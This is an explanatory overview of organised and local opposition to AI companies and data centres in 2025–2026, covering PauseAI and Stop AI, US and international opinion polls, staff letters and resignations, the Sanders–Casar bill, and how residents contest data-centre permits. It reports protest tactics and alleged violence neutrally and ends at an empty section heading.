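# Public backlash against AI companies, data-centre opposition and the rhetoric of violence

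## AI companies, data centres and the groups that campaign against them

Public hostility built up during 2025 and 2026 towards the companies that make the most capable artificial intelligence and towards the data centres where they train and run it. Most opponents act lawfully by voting, marching, writing to their representatives and attending planning meetings. A small number have made threats or allegedly carried out attacks, the best known being the attempted firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026. Opponents have different reasons for their hostility, and the organised groups among them disagree about tactics, sometimes bitterly.

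### Companies and data centres

Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. A model is a very long list of numbers. To train one, a company feeds in enormous amounts of text and other data, and computers repeatedly adjust the numbers until the outputs improve. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes computing power, because every reply requires more calculations with those numbers. With enough users, running a model can take more computing power than training it.

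The chips have to sit close together because they constantly exchange results during training, and they turn almost all their electricity into heat. So a data centre of this kind is a building or campus full of computers, with very large power connections and enough cooling to remove the heat.

A data-centre campus that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is as much as roughly 830,000 US homes use, if each uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. A campus seldom draws its full rated power around the clock, so a project listed at one gigawatt on its planning application will probably use somewhat less, though still as much as the homes in a large city.

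### What people object to

Six complaints come up again and again.

- Extinction risk, also called existential risk or "x-risk", is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. The usual fear is of a system more capable than its makers, which they can neither control nor switch off.
- Many people expect AI to take their job, or their children's, faster than new work appears.
- Neighbours of a data centre worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Some ask their town, county or state for a moratorium, a temporary legal ban on new projects.
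- A few firms and their owners may end up with most of the wealth and most of the say. PauseAI Global (2026), a campaign group, objects in its charter to "a handful of developers behind closed doors" deciding about the technology for everyone else.
- Governments and employers can use AI to fight wars and to watch people. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who studies anti-technology extremism, made this point to the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*: people see AI in warfare, in the monitoring of workers and in the monitoring of demonstrators, and conclude that a technological oligarchy wants to control them.
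- Artists object that companies trained models on their work without asking and now sell a substitute for it. Parents and teachers worry about what chatbots do to children.

People who share one of these complaints don't necessarily share the others. A farmer might fight a neighbouring data centre and still use a chatbot for the farm's paperwork. Someone convinced of extinction risk may not object to the water use and may consider the copyright dispute irrelevant. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, describes the writer Émile Torres, for example, as a prominent supporter of Stop AI, the most radical of the protest groups, and a prominent critic of both the AI-safety field and effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much of that field.

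The groups care about these distinctions. Two readers defending PauseAI, the largest of the protest groups, complained under Transformer's guide about the label "anti-AI", and the outlet added a clarification. One of them suggested "anti-AGI" instead, meaning opposed to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In its statement of values, PauseAI tells members that using AI is fine and mentions that it uses AI models to translate its own website. It also says it welcomes people with any worry about AI, such as extinction, cybersecurity or democracy, as long as they want the same pause.

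That openness carries risks for PauseAI. A founding director of PauseAI Australia guessed that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The guess, one volunteer's impression from one country, appears in a comment on the fullest account of PauseAI's strategy, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes. It fits two of the possible failures the essay lists: the public coming to see PauseAI as Luddite, and newcomers pulling it away from its purpose.

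By autumn 2026, people with very different complaints were marching for the same demand. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which calls for a US protest on 20 October, lists 22 partner organisations. They include National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, several youth groups, and Evitable, which the AI researcher David Krueger set up to organise the public against society-wide risks from AI. PauseAI and Stop AI are not listed. In Britain, Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a similar mix of scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren.

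### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Meindertsma put a job on hold out of worry about extinction risk, and the group's first public act was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, which only a handful of people attended. The name echoes an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Goldman reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder.

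PauseAI demands a worldwide pause on developing the most advanced general-purpose AI, which a binding treaty would eventually enforce. It says it does not want a permanent stop. Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better one if it turned up, but they argue that a movement needs one demand simple enough to organise around.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement is needed because expert briefings are not enough. An expert may largely persuade a member of the European Parliament, who then does nothing because no voter has ever raised the subject and a rich industry is pushing the other way. Da Rui and Fournes say they met something close to this in Brussels in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them and asked for more public support. On this view, a protest is mainly a way to show politicians how many people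 care. The argument sounds right for a politician who is already half convinced. It applies less well to one who thinks the whole worry is mistaken, and da Rui and Fournes leave persuading such politicians mostly to experts and policy groups.

PauseAI is small for something with such an aim. Da Rui and Fournes, writing in about June 2026, give these figures:

- spending of under $600,000 since 2023
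- an organised presence in more than 15 countries, though none yet in Asia
- thousands of supporters and volunteers, with about 200 people a month applying to volunteer
- around 300 participants at its largest protest, in London in February 2026, which it organised jointly with groups concerned about present-day harms

These figures come from a fundraising appeal, so the flattering ones deserve some caution, but the budget is not one of them. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, puts the Future of Life Institute's 2024 spending at $17 million. PauseAI had expected to run out of money in October 2026, but a donation should keep it running for about two more months.

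PauseAI US is a separate organisation and has always been one legally. It registered as a Californian non-profit on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI's legal notices, about three weeks before the Dutch group set up its own foundation. Its founder and director, Holly Elmore, has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. The group organises volunteers and lobbies lawmakers, and describes itself as a small team. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a grant of $200,000 and summarises the group's message as a plea not to build powerful AI until people know how to keep it safe.

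PauseAI and PauseAI US want much the same thing, but by 1 September 2026 PauseAI had publicly withdrawn its endorsement of Elmore's leadership. According to passages that commenters quoted under the announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI was willing to condemn what people at AI companies do, but held that attacking their character went against its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI also seems to have worried about driving off people it hoped to win over. Elmore holds that working for the companies and defending them are both wrong, and that there is no polite way to tell people so. Several commenters who disliked Elmore's manner still thought it absurd to count harsh judgements of character as violence, and they have a point, since doing so stretches the word a long way.

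### Stop AI and the split over breaking the law

The earlier and better-known split was over whether to break the law. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow. Reichstadter had been a jeweller for 20 years and had protested over climate and abortion rights, including by climbing a bridge in Washington in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. In 2024 the two founded Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. The group grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag and wants to end the development of AGI, whereas PauseAI wants to pause it.

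"I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI US gave the same reason in a statement reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, saying that the leadership would not let the pair do illegal things such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors.

Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted direct action, meaning protest that physically obstructs its target, often by breaking the law, but without violence to people. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. In the autumn, as a trial over the blockades approached, someone from the defence side walked on stage at a public event and served Altman with a subpoena to appear at the trial. The tactic got a very small group into the national news.

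Stop AI and PauseAI both forbid violence. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, notes that Stop AI counts damage to property as violence. PauseAI does too, and it also bans trespass and obstruction. Under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, people at its protests pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law and report anyone who breaks the rules. Volunteers for PauseAI US sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. The two groups therefore disagree about peaceful lawbreaking, such as sitting in a doorway until the police come.

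PauseAI argues against Stop AI's approach on grounds of reputation. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a lasting movement needs four kinds of people: ordinary citizens who accept the cause, reformers who work inside institutions, "change agents" who organise the public, and rebels who force the issue from the margins. They put PauseAI among the change agents. If the public mistook it for a rebel group, they think, it would lose the respectability that lets a cautious person join. They accept that radical activists help by widening the range of opinions people will discuss, but they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. The case for Stop AI's approach is that if the danger is as near as both groups say, a few arrests for blocking a door seem minor by comparison. The two groups are making different guesses about what moves the public,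 and neither has existed long enough to show which is right.

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over alleged threats by Stop AI co-founder Kirchner, who had reportedly talked of abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed both founders during 2025, although UnHerd reported that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes. Five people now jointly lead the group and say they are firmly committed to nonviolence.

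Direct action has spread to others. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office ended on 10 August 2026 when 13 students were removed.

### Researchers, accelerationists and critics

A few more names recur in the arguments over AI and violence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has warned about extinction risk for longer than almost anyone and now drafts proposals for governing AI. Yudkowsky also co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a short statement on extinction risk in May 2023, which Altman signed. ControlAI lobbies politicians and does not hold demonstrations.

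Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, and tend to call people who warn of extinction "doomers". Other writers criticise the AI-risk movement for different reasons. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks talk of imminent doom can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Torres distrusts the movement's philosophy but still wants the companies stopped.

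### Chronology

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a pause.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI in Utrecht, and the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- 2024: PauseAI US registers in California in January, and in the same year Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI.
- November 2025: OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices over alleged threats.
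- April 2026: A 20-year-old man allegedly tries to firebomb Altman's home.
- September to December 2026: PauseAI and PauseAI US are publicly at odds as the period opens. On 20 October protesters across the United States demand a freeze on AI, some of them outside OpenAI's headquarters, as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports. December is about as far as PauseAI's money would stretch on its summer forecast.

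## How public concern about AI is measured and expressed

PauseAI's largest march drew about 300 people. Polls suggest that more than half of American adults share at least some of the unease behind it, though the share depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent US surveys for Our World in Data and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

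### Three polls and their questions

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether they feel more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest results, from a survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The question measures mood, so someone who is more concerned than excited about AI may still think it is worth having.

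Gallup and Bentley University ask people whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% said more harm, 9% said more good and 52% said equal amounts.

Two polling firms, one Democratic and one Republican, interviewed 1,000 registered voters for NBC News (2026) between 27 February and 3 March. They asked voters to rate their feelings towards a list of politicians, parties and institutions, which also included "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence", on a five-point scale. AI scored 26% positive and 46% negative, a net rating of -20, and only the Democratic Party and Iran had lower net ratings. When the same voters were later asked to choose between two statements, 57% chose the one saying that AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 34% chose the one saying that its benefits outweigh its risks.

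| Poll | What people chose between | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | more concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, 2026 | more harm, more good, or equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| NBC News, March 2026 | feelings on a five-point scale with "neutral" in the centre | 46% | 27% | 26% |
| NBC News, March 2026 | risks outweigh benefits, or benefits outweigh risks | 57% | 2% (volunteered) | 34% |

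### How a middle option changes the answer

Polls differ on whether most Americans think AI does more harm than good. Only 39% said so in Gallup's poll, while NBC's similar question about risks and benefits suggests that a clear majority do. Most of the difference probably arises because Gallup offered a middle option and NBC didn't.

NBC's poll has no middle option, so people who see both sides have to pick one. Its share of pessimists is 18 points higher than Gallup's, and its share of optimists is 25 points higher. NBC's poll therefore has the more alarming headline but also finds far more people who are on balance in favour of AI. Pessimists outnumber optimists by more than four to one in Gallup's poll and by less than two to one in NBC's.

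The two polls aren't perfectly comparable. NBC interviewed registered voters while Gallup interviewed adults in general, and a risk might happen, whereas a harm may already have happened. NBC's own two questions are a useful check because the same people answered both. Without a neutral option, the negative share rose from 46% to 57% and the positive share from 26% to 34%. Both shares were again higher, though the shift was smaller than between the two polls.

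Poll results also depend on whether the question is about people's own lives or society at large. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans about AI in their day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm than good, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That is 16 points above Gallup's figure for society at large, though a newspaper could describe both results in the same words.

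Offering a middle answer seems more informative here, because "equal amounts of harm and good" is a sensible opinion about a technology that can read a mammogram and also fake a voice. A forced choice may be the better guide to how people would vote on a ballot with only two options.

### The trend since 2023

In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In Gallup's surveys, the share who see AI as harmful fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who see AI as harmful in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026.

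Polls only partly support the claim that Americans turned against AI in 2025 and 2026. Gallup and Quinnipiac both show opinion worsening sharply since 2025, but neither Pew nor Gallup shows much change in the country as a whole since 2023. None of these questions measures how strongly people feel or how high AI ranks among their worries, and either could have risen even if the headline percentage did not change.

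Concern about jobs has risen more consistently. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pew asked about the next 20 years and found 71% expecting fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 79%, up from 73% a year earlier.

### Which fears rank highest

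The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest survey of specific fears about AI. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Each person saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked the ones that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic used a low threshold, counting anyone who chose "somewhat worried" or above.

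Job loss was the most common worry, at 64%, and ranked first in every state. Cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) followed at 56%, and misinformation at 52%. No other harm worried a majority. Respondents picked criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue", the item closest to what PauseAI and Stop AI campaign about.

Anthropic's write-up gives no percentage for "going rogue", but fewer than half of respondents worried about any one harm outside the top three, and at least a quarter worried about each of the 20 harms. So roughly between a quarter and a half of Americans were at least somewhat worried in late 2025 about AI escaping control. That is a large share, though well below the share worried about job loss. Worrying about rogue AI doesn't necessarily mean believing in extinction risk, since a system could escape control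 and do much less harm than killing everyone.

Control looks far more important when pollsters ask a different kind of question, about what the government should prioritise. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults thought the US government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. The answers to the two kinds of question are compatible, because respondents can easily agree that machines should stay under human control, and can want a safeguard without worrying much about the danger.

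Anthropic also asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, and let people choose three answers. Legal liability for AI companies was the most common choice, at 47%, followed by putting safety ahead of growth, at 44%. Independent watchdogs got 29% and slowing AI development 27%. Campaigners for a pause can fairly cite majorities who think AI is moving too fast, but most people did not choose slowing it down as a remedy.

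Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic, which published the results, has an interest in public opinion about AI, but a company shading its results would be unlikely to publish one so unfavourable to AI companies.

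### Experts, company staff and everyone else

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, compares the views of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, using polls that Pew ran between August and October 2024. Among experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The figures were 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. Few people in either group expected a positive impact on elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

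Pew defined experts as people in the United States who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and whose work related to AI. They know the technology, but they also chose it as a career, so some of their optimism probably predates their expertise. The answers are also two years old.

The same Stanford report covers a forecasting study that compared the public's predictions about specific AI milestones with those of experts. Where the two groups disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. On the whole, the public also views AI less favourably than experts do.

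*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it compared Anthropic staff with the public. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff in August 2026. Asked whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 39% of the public and 91% of staff said yes. More than half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

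Sacher and colleagues also found that the two groups reason about unemployment in mostly the same way. In both, the people who expect AI to take over more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. If that pattern holds as AI improves, and workers adopt the staff's view of what it can do, they should become more worried about jobs.

In Anthropic's earlier survey, by contrast, 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, against 70% of people who don't use it at all. Using AI may reduce people's worry by showing them its limits or making them better at working alongside it, or people who worry less may take it up first. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

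### Outside the United States

Americans' views of AI aren't shared everywhere. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, and Stanford HAI reprints the results. Across all the countries, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. Yet 52% said such products make them nervous. The two figures total more than 100%, so many people must have agreed with both statements.

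Indonesians and Chinese people were the most excited about AI. North Americans and Europeans were mostly less excited and more nervous, although the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks had risen since 2022 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. In India, nervousness rose 14 points in a year.

Countries differed most on jobs. More than 60% of respondents in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected the reverse. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. People who fear a technology and don't expect the government to restrain it have more reason than most to protest, which may partly explain why so much of the organised opposition is American, though the survey didn't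 test this.

### Age, sex and party

Young Americans used to be the least worried about AI, but they no longer are. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47% over the same period. The national figure stayed flat partly because these changes offset each other. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, when the national figure was 39%.

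The starkest number is a net rating of -44 among voters aged 18 to 34, which Smith (2026) reports in *Poll*, NBC's article on the results of its poll. That group made up about a quarter of the sample, or roughly 250 people, so the rating could easily be off by nine or ten points either way, though it would still be strongly negative.

Smith reports results by sex only in combination with age. Women aged 18 to 49 gave AI a net rating of -41, while men over 50 gave it +2, among the warmest ratings from any group. But Pew found people aged 65 and over the most concerned, at 59%. Older women may be much gloomier about AI than older men. The two polls also asked about different feelings, and people can feel warmly towards AI while being nervous about where it is heading.

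Concern about jobs is the most likely reason young people have soured on AI. In Gallup's survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expect AI to cut jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Micah Roberts, a Republican pollster who worked on the NBC poll, told Smith that worries about jobs were especially relevant to younger voters and to women under 50. In 2026, 41% of under-30s also told Gallup that they had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 29%.

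Roberts said that negativity towards AI drops as education rises, but Anthropic found that people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than those whose education ended at high school or earlier. Better-educated people seem to be more worried about office jobs but more positive about AI overall.

Democrats seem to have replaced Republicans as the party more worried about AI. Republicans had been more worried since 2021, but the gap had closed by Pew's June 2025 survey. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports the shares as 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. In the NBC poll nine months later, Republicans were evenly split, 33% positive and 33% negative, while Democrats were 20% positive and 56% negative. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports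 a similar divide for September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The three questions were different, so the results don't prove a trend, but Democrats were more hostile than Republicans in both of the more recent polls.

That hostility hasn't yet led voters to favour one party on AI. A third of the voters NBC polled thought neither party was good at dealing with AI, and the rest who gave an answer split almost evenly between preferring the Republicans, preferring the Democrats and seeing no difference. In Anthropic's survey, majorities of both Democrats (79%) and Republicans (68%) wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI.

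### Disliking AI and using it

Americans are using AI more while thinking less of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both trends in its headline. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed Americans for Elon University in May 2026 and found that 65% had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same survey, 64% agreed that AI would undermine their sense of purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks. Because the two shares sum to 129%, at least 29% of those surveyed must have both held that view and used such a tool in the past week.

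People can use chatbots and still be concerned about AI. They judge a chatbot by whether it helps with the task in front of them, but when a pollster asks about AI in general, they think about employers, schools and elections, where one person's refusal to use it would change nothing.

Some AI use isn't entirely voluntary. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters had used an AI tool in the previous two or three months. The share was 77% among professionals and managers, 50% among blue-collar workers and 30% among retired people. "There's clearly a work component that is tied to this," Roberts told Smith. Anthropic asked people how much AI involvement they wanted in 14 kinds of work task. Even for research and data analysis, where they rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted none in their own job.

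Users also have misgivings about themselves. Of the chatbot users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 51% said they felt lazy at least some of the time when they used one, and 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on it. Most still described their experience as generally positive.

"Use" covers a wide range, though. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. In Anthropic's survey, 6% used it every day both at work and at home. These heavy users worried less about every harm listed and were much less inclined to slow development down. But heavy use doesn't seem to reduce support for government involvement, which 74% of them wanted, against 71% of everyone.

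### Letters and resignations

Very few people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI act on that concern. Of those who do, the people with the most standing often work in the industry. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, but the companies continued. The major letter of 2026 was written by the companies' own staff and addressed to the government.

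On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research. This request is more modest than PauseAI's, since the signatories wanted a working way to slow development but did not say when it should be used.

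Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would write rules to suit themselves. The title of Amodei's essay echoes the employees' letter, but the order of events alone doesn't show whether the letter changed any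 executive's mind.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged after the resignation, according to issue 81 of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

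By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

*Pacing the Frontier* carried weight because its signatories still worked at the companies. If everyone who shared their worries followed the advice to leave, a similar letter a year later would have fewer signatories, and the remaining staff would be those least inclined to object. The case for leaving is that worried employees also benefit a company, since their presence reassures outsiders whether or not anyone listens to them. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much influence these employees have, which outsiders can't easily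 judge.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also note that in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

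The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, so the statement attacks its reputation more than any single product. It also added pressure by coming as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Accelerationists signed alongside safety researchers, and the two groups almost certainly wanted different things from Anthropic. Someone who thinks AI should go faster may simply resent a competitor that preaches caution, and counting signatures doesn't separate that person from one who fears extinction.

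### Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Street protesters have been fewer than the letter-writers and have mostly asked for more. PauseAI's marchers want a worldwide pause, and October's US walkout called for a freeze. The people who blockaded OpenAI, and Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, want work on AGI to end altogether.

None of these protests got a company to stop, but they did attract news coverage, and the blockades led to a trial. Turnout depends on organisation, weather and whether people can get the day off, so a march of a few hundred people is weak evidence about public opinion in either direction and doesn't refute the polls.

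### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

The dispute is over the bill's list of precursors to superintelligence. A ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late to be useful, so the drafters had to prohibit some of the steps towards it. But the earlier the prohibited steps, the more ordinary technology the ban covers. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to systems already in use.

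In November Casar named a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, a narrower measure. The employees' letter raised a similar concern but asked for a way to control the pace rather than a ban. Sanders has kept to the broader demand. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged both a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

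## How local opposition to a data centre works

Opponents of data centres have won far more binding decisions than campaigners for a national ban on superintelligence, mainly because towns and counties control what gets built on their land. Data centres typically need no federal permits (Hunter 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). On 3 December President Trump signed a law to speed up federal permitting, but it leaves most decisions about data centres to states and localities.

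### From land purchase to permits

The order of the steps varies between states, and some steps overlap. A developer usually starts by finding land near high-voltage power lines. It often uses a company with an unfamiliar name to take an option on the land, the right to buy it later at an agreed price, and asks local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement. At this point only the landowner and those officials have any say. Residents can file public-records requests if they hear a rumour, or press for a rule against such agreements. Some states now restrict these agreements, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026), a bulletin from a research project that tracks the opposition.

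The land then needs the right zoning, the legal category that sets what an owner may build. If the site lies outside a city, the developer may also ask the city to annex it, often to get city water. A planning commission makes a recommendation, and the elected council or county board votes. Where data centres are a "by-right" use, the developer doesn't need that vote, and staff only check the plans against the rules. Ending by-right status is therefore one of the most useful changes opponents can ask for. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* lists Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia among many that have switched to special permits, which require site assessments, noise studies and public hearings.

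Most residents first get involved at the hearing. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, describes small groups that form around a single proposal, write letters and speak at meetings. These groups have little money, but their members live, and usually vote, where the officials do. National organisations such as the Sierra Club can add paid staff and lawyers. Hearings have sometimes ended in arrests, and some officials have received threats. A commission's refusal isn't final. Fort Worth's zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus on 11 July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later.

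Local and state officials also decide whether to reduce the developer's taxes, and opponents can demand that they refuse or attach conditions. In King George County, Virginia, the board of supervisors approved a $6 billion Amazon project with a tax abatement in December 2023. A newly elected board voted in early 2024 to renegotiate. That April, it voted to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land, which could have returned the land to agricultural use.

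The developer next needs contracts for power and water. The electric utility has to agree to supply the site and may need to build a substation and new lines. A state commission usually regulates what a private utility charges, and residents or consumer groups can argue their case before it. A city or water district decides whether to supply the water. Finally, state agencies issue environmental permits and the local government issues building permits, and opponents can object to these or challenge them in court. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), written for developers, describes a Pennsylvania law that bars the state from issuing its permits until the local government consents.

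Opponents who lose a vote on a data centre can try to remove the officials who supported it. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for backing a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it in July. In November 2024 residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had supported an Amazon project. Elsewhere residents have petitioned to force a public vote, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

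### Peculiar and Powhatan

Opponents of a $1.5 billion data centre in Peculiar, Missouri, defeated it within months. After Diode Ventures proposed the project, residents formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar, which objected to the noise, the look of the buildings and the effect on house prices. After protests in June 2024, the town's board of aldermen sent the proposal back to its planning committee in August. On 3 October the planning commission announced an ordinance that would remove data centres from the town's zoning rules. It took effect on 17 October, leaving Diode with no legal way to build.

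A similar campaign failed in Powhatan County, Virginia, where Province Group wanted to build a 300-megawatt campus worth about $3 billion. In July 2024 the planning commission postponed its decision amid complaints about noise, traffic and the environment, but on 28 October the county approved the project by 3 votes to 2. The campus still needed a new substation and power lines from the utility, Dominion Energy, which opponents could also contest.

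Data Center Watch, whose first report covers both stories, listed the Powhatan project as "delayed" in March 2025, five months after the county approved it.

### Complaints about bills, water and noise

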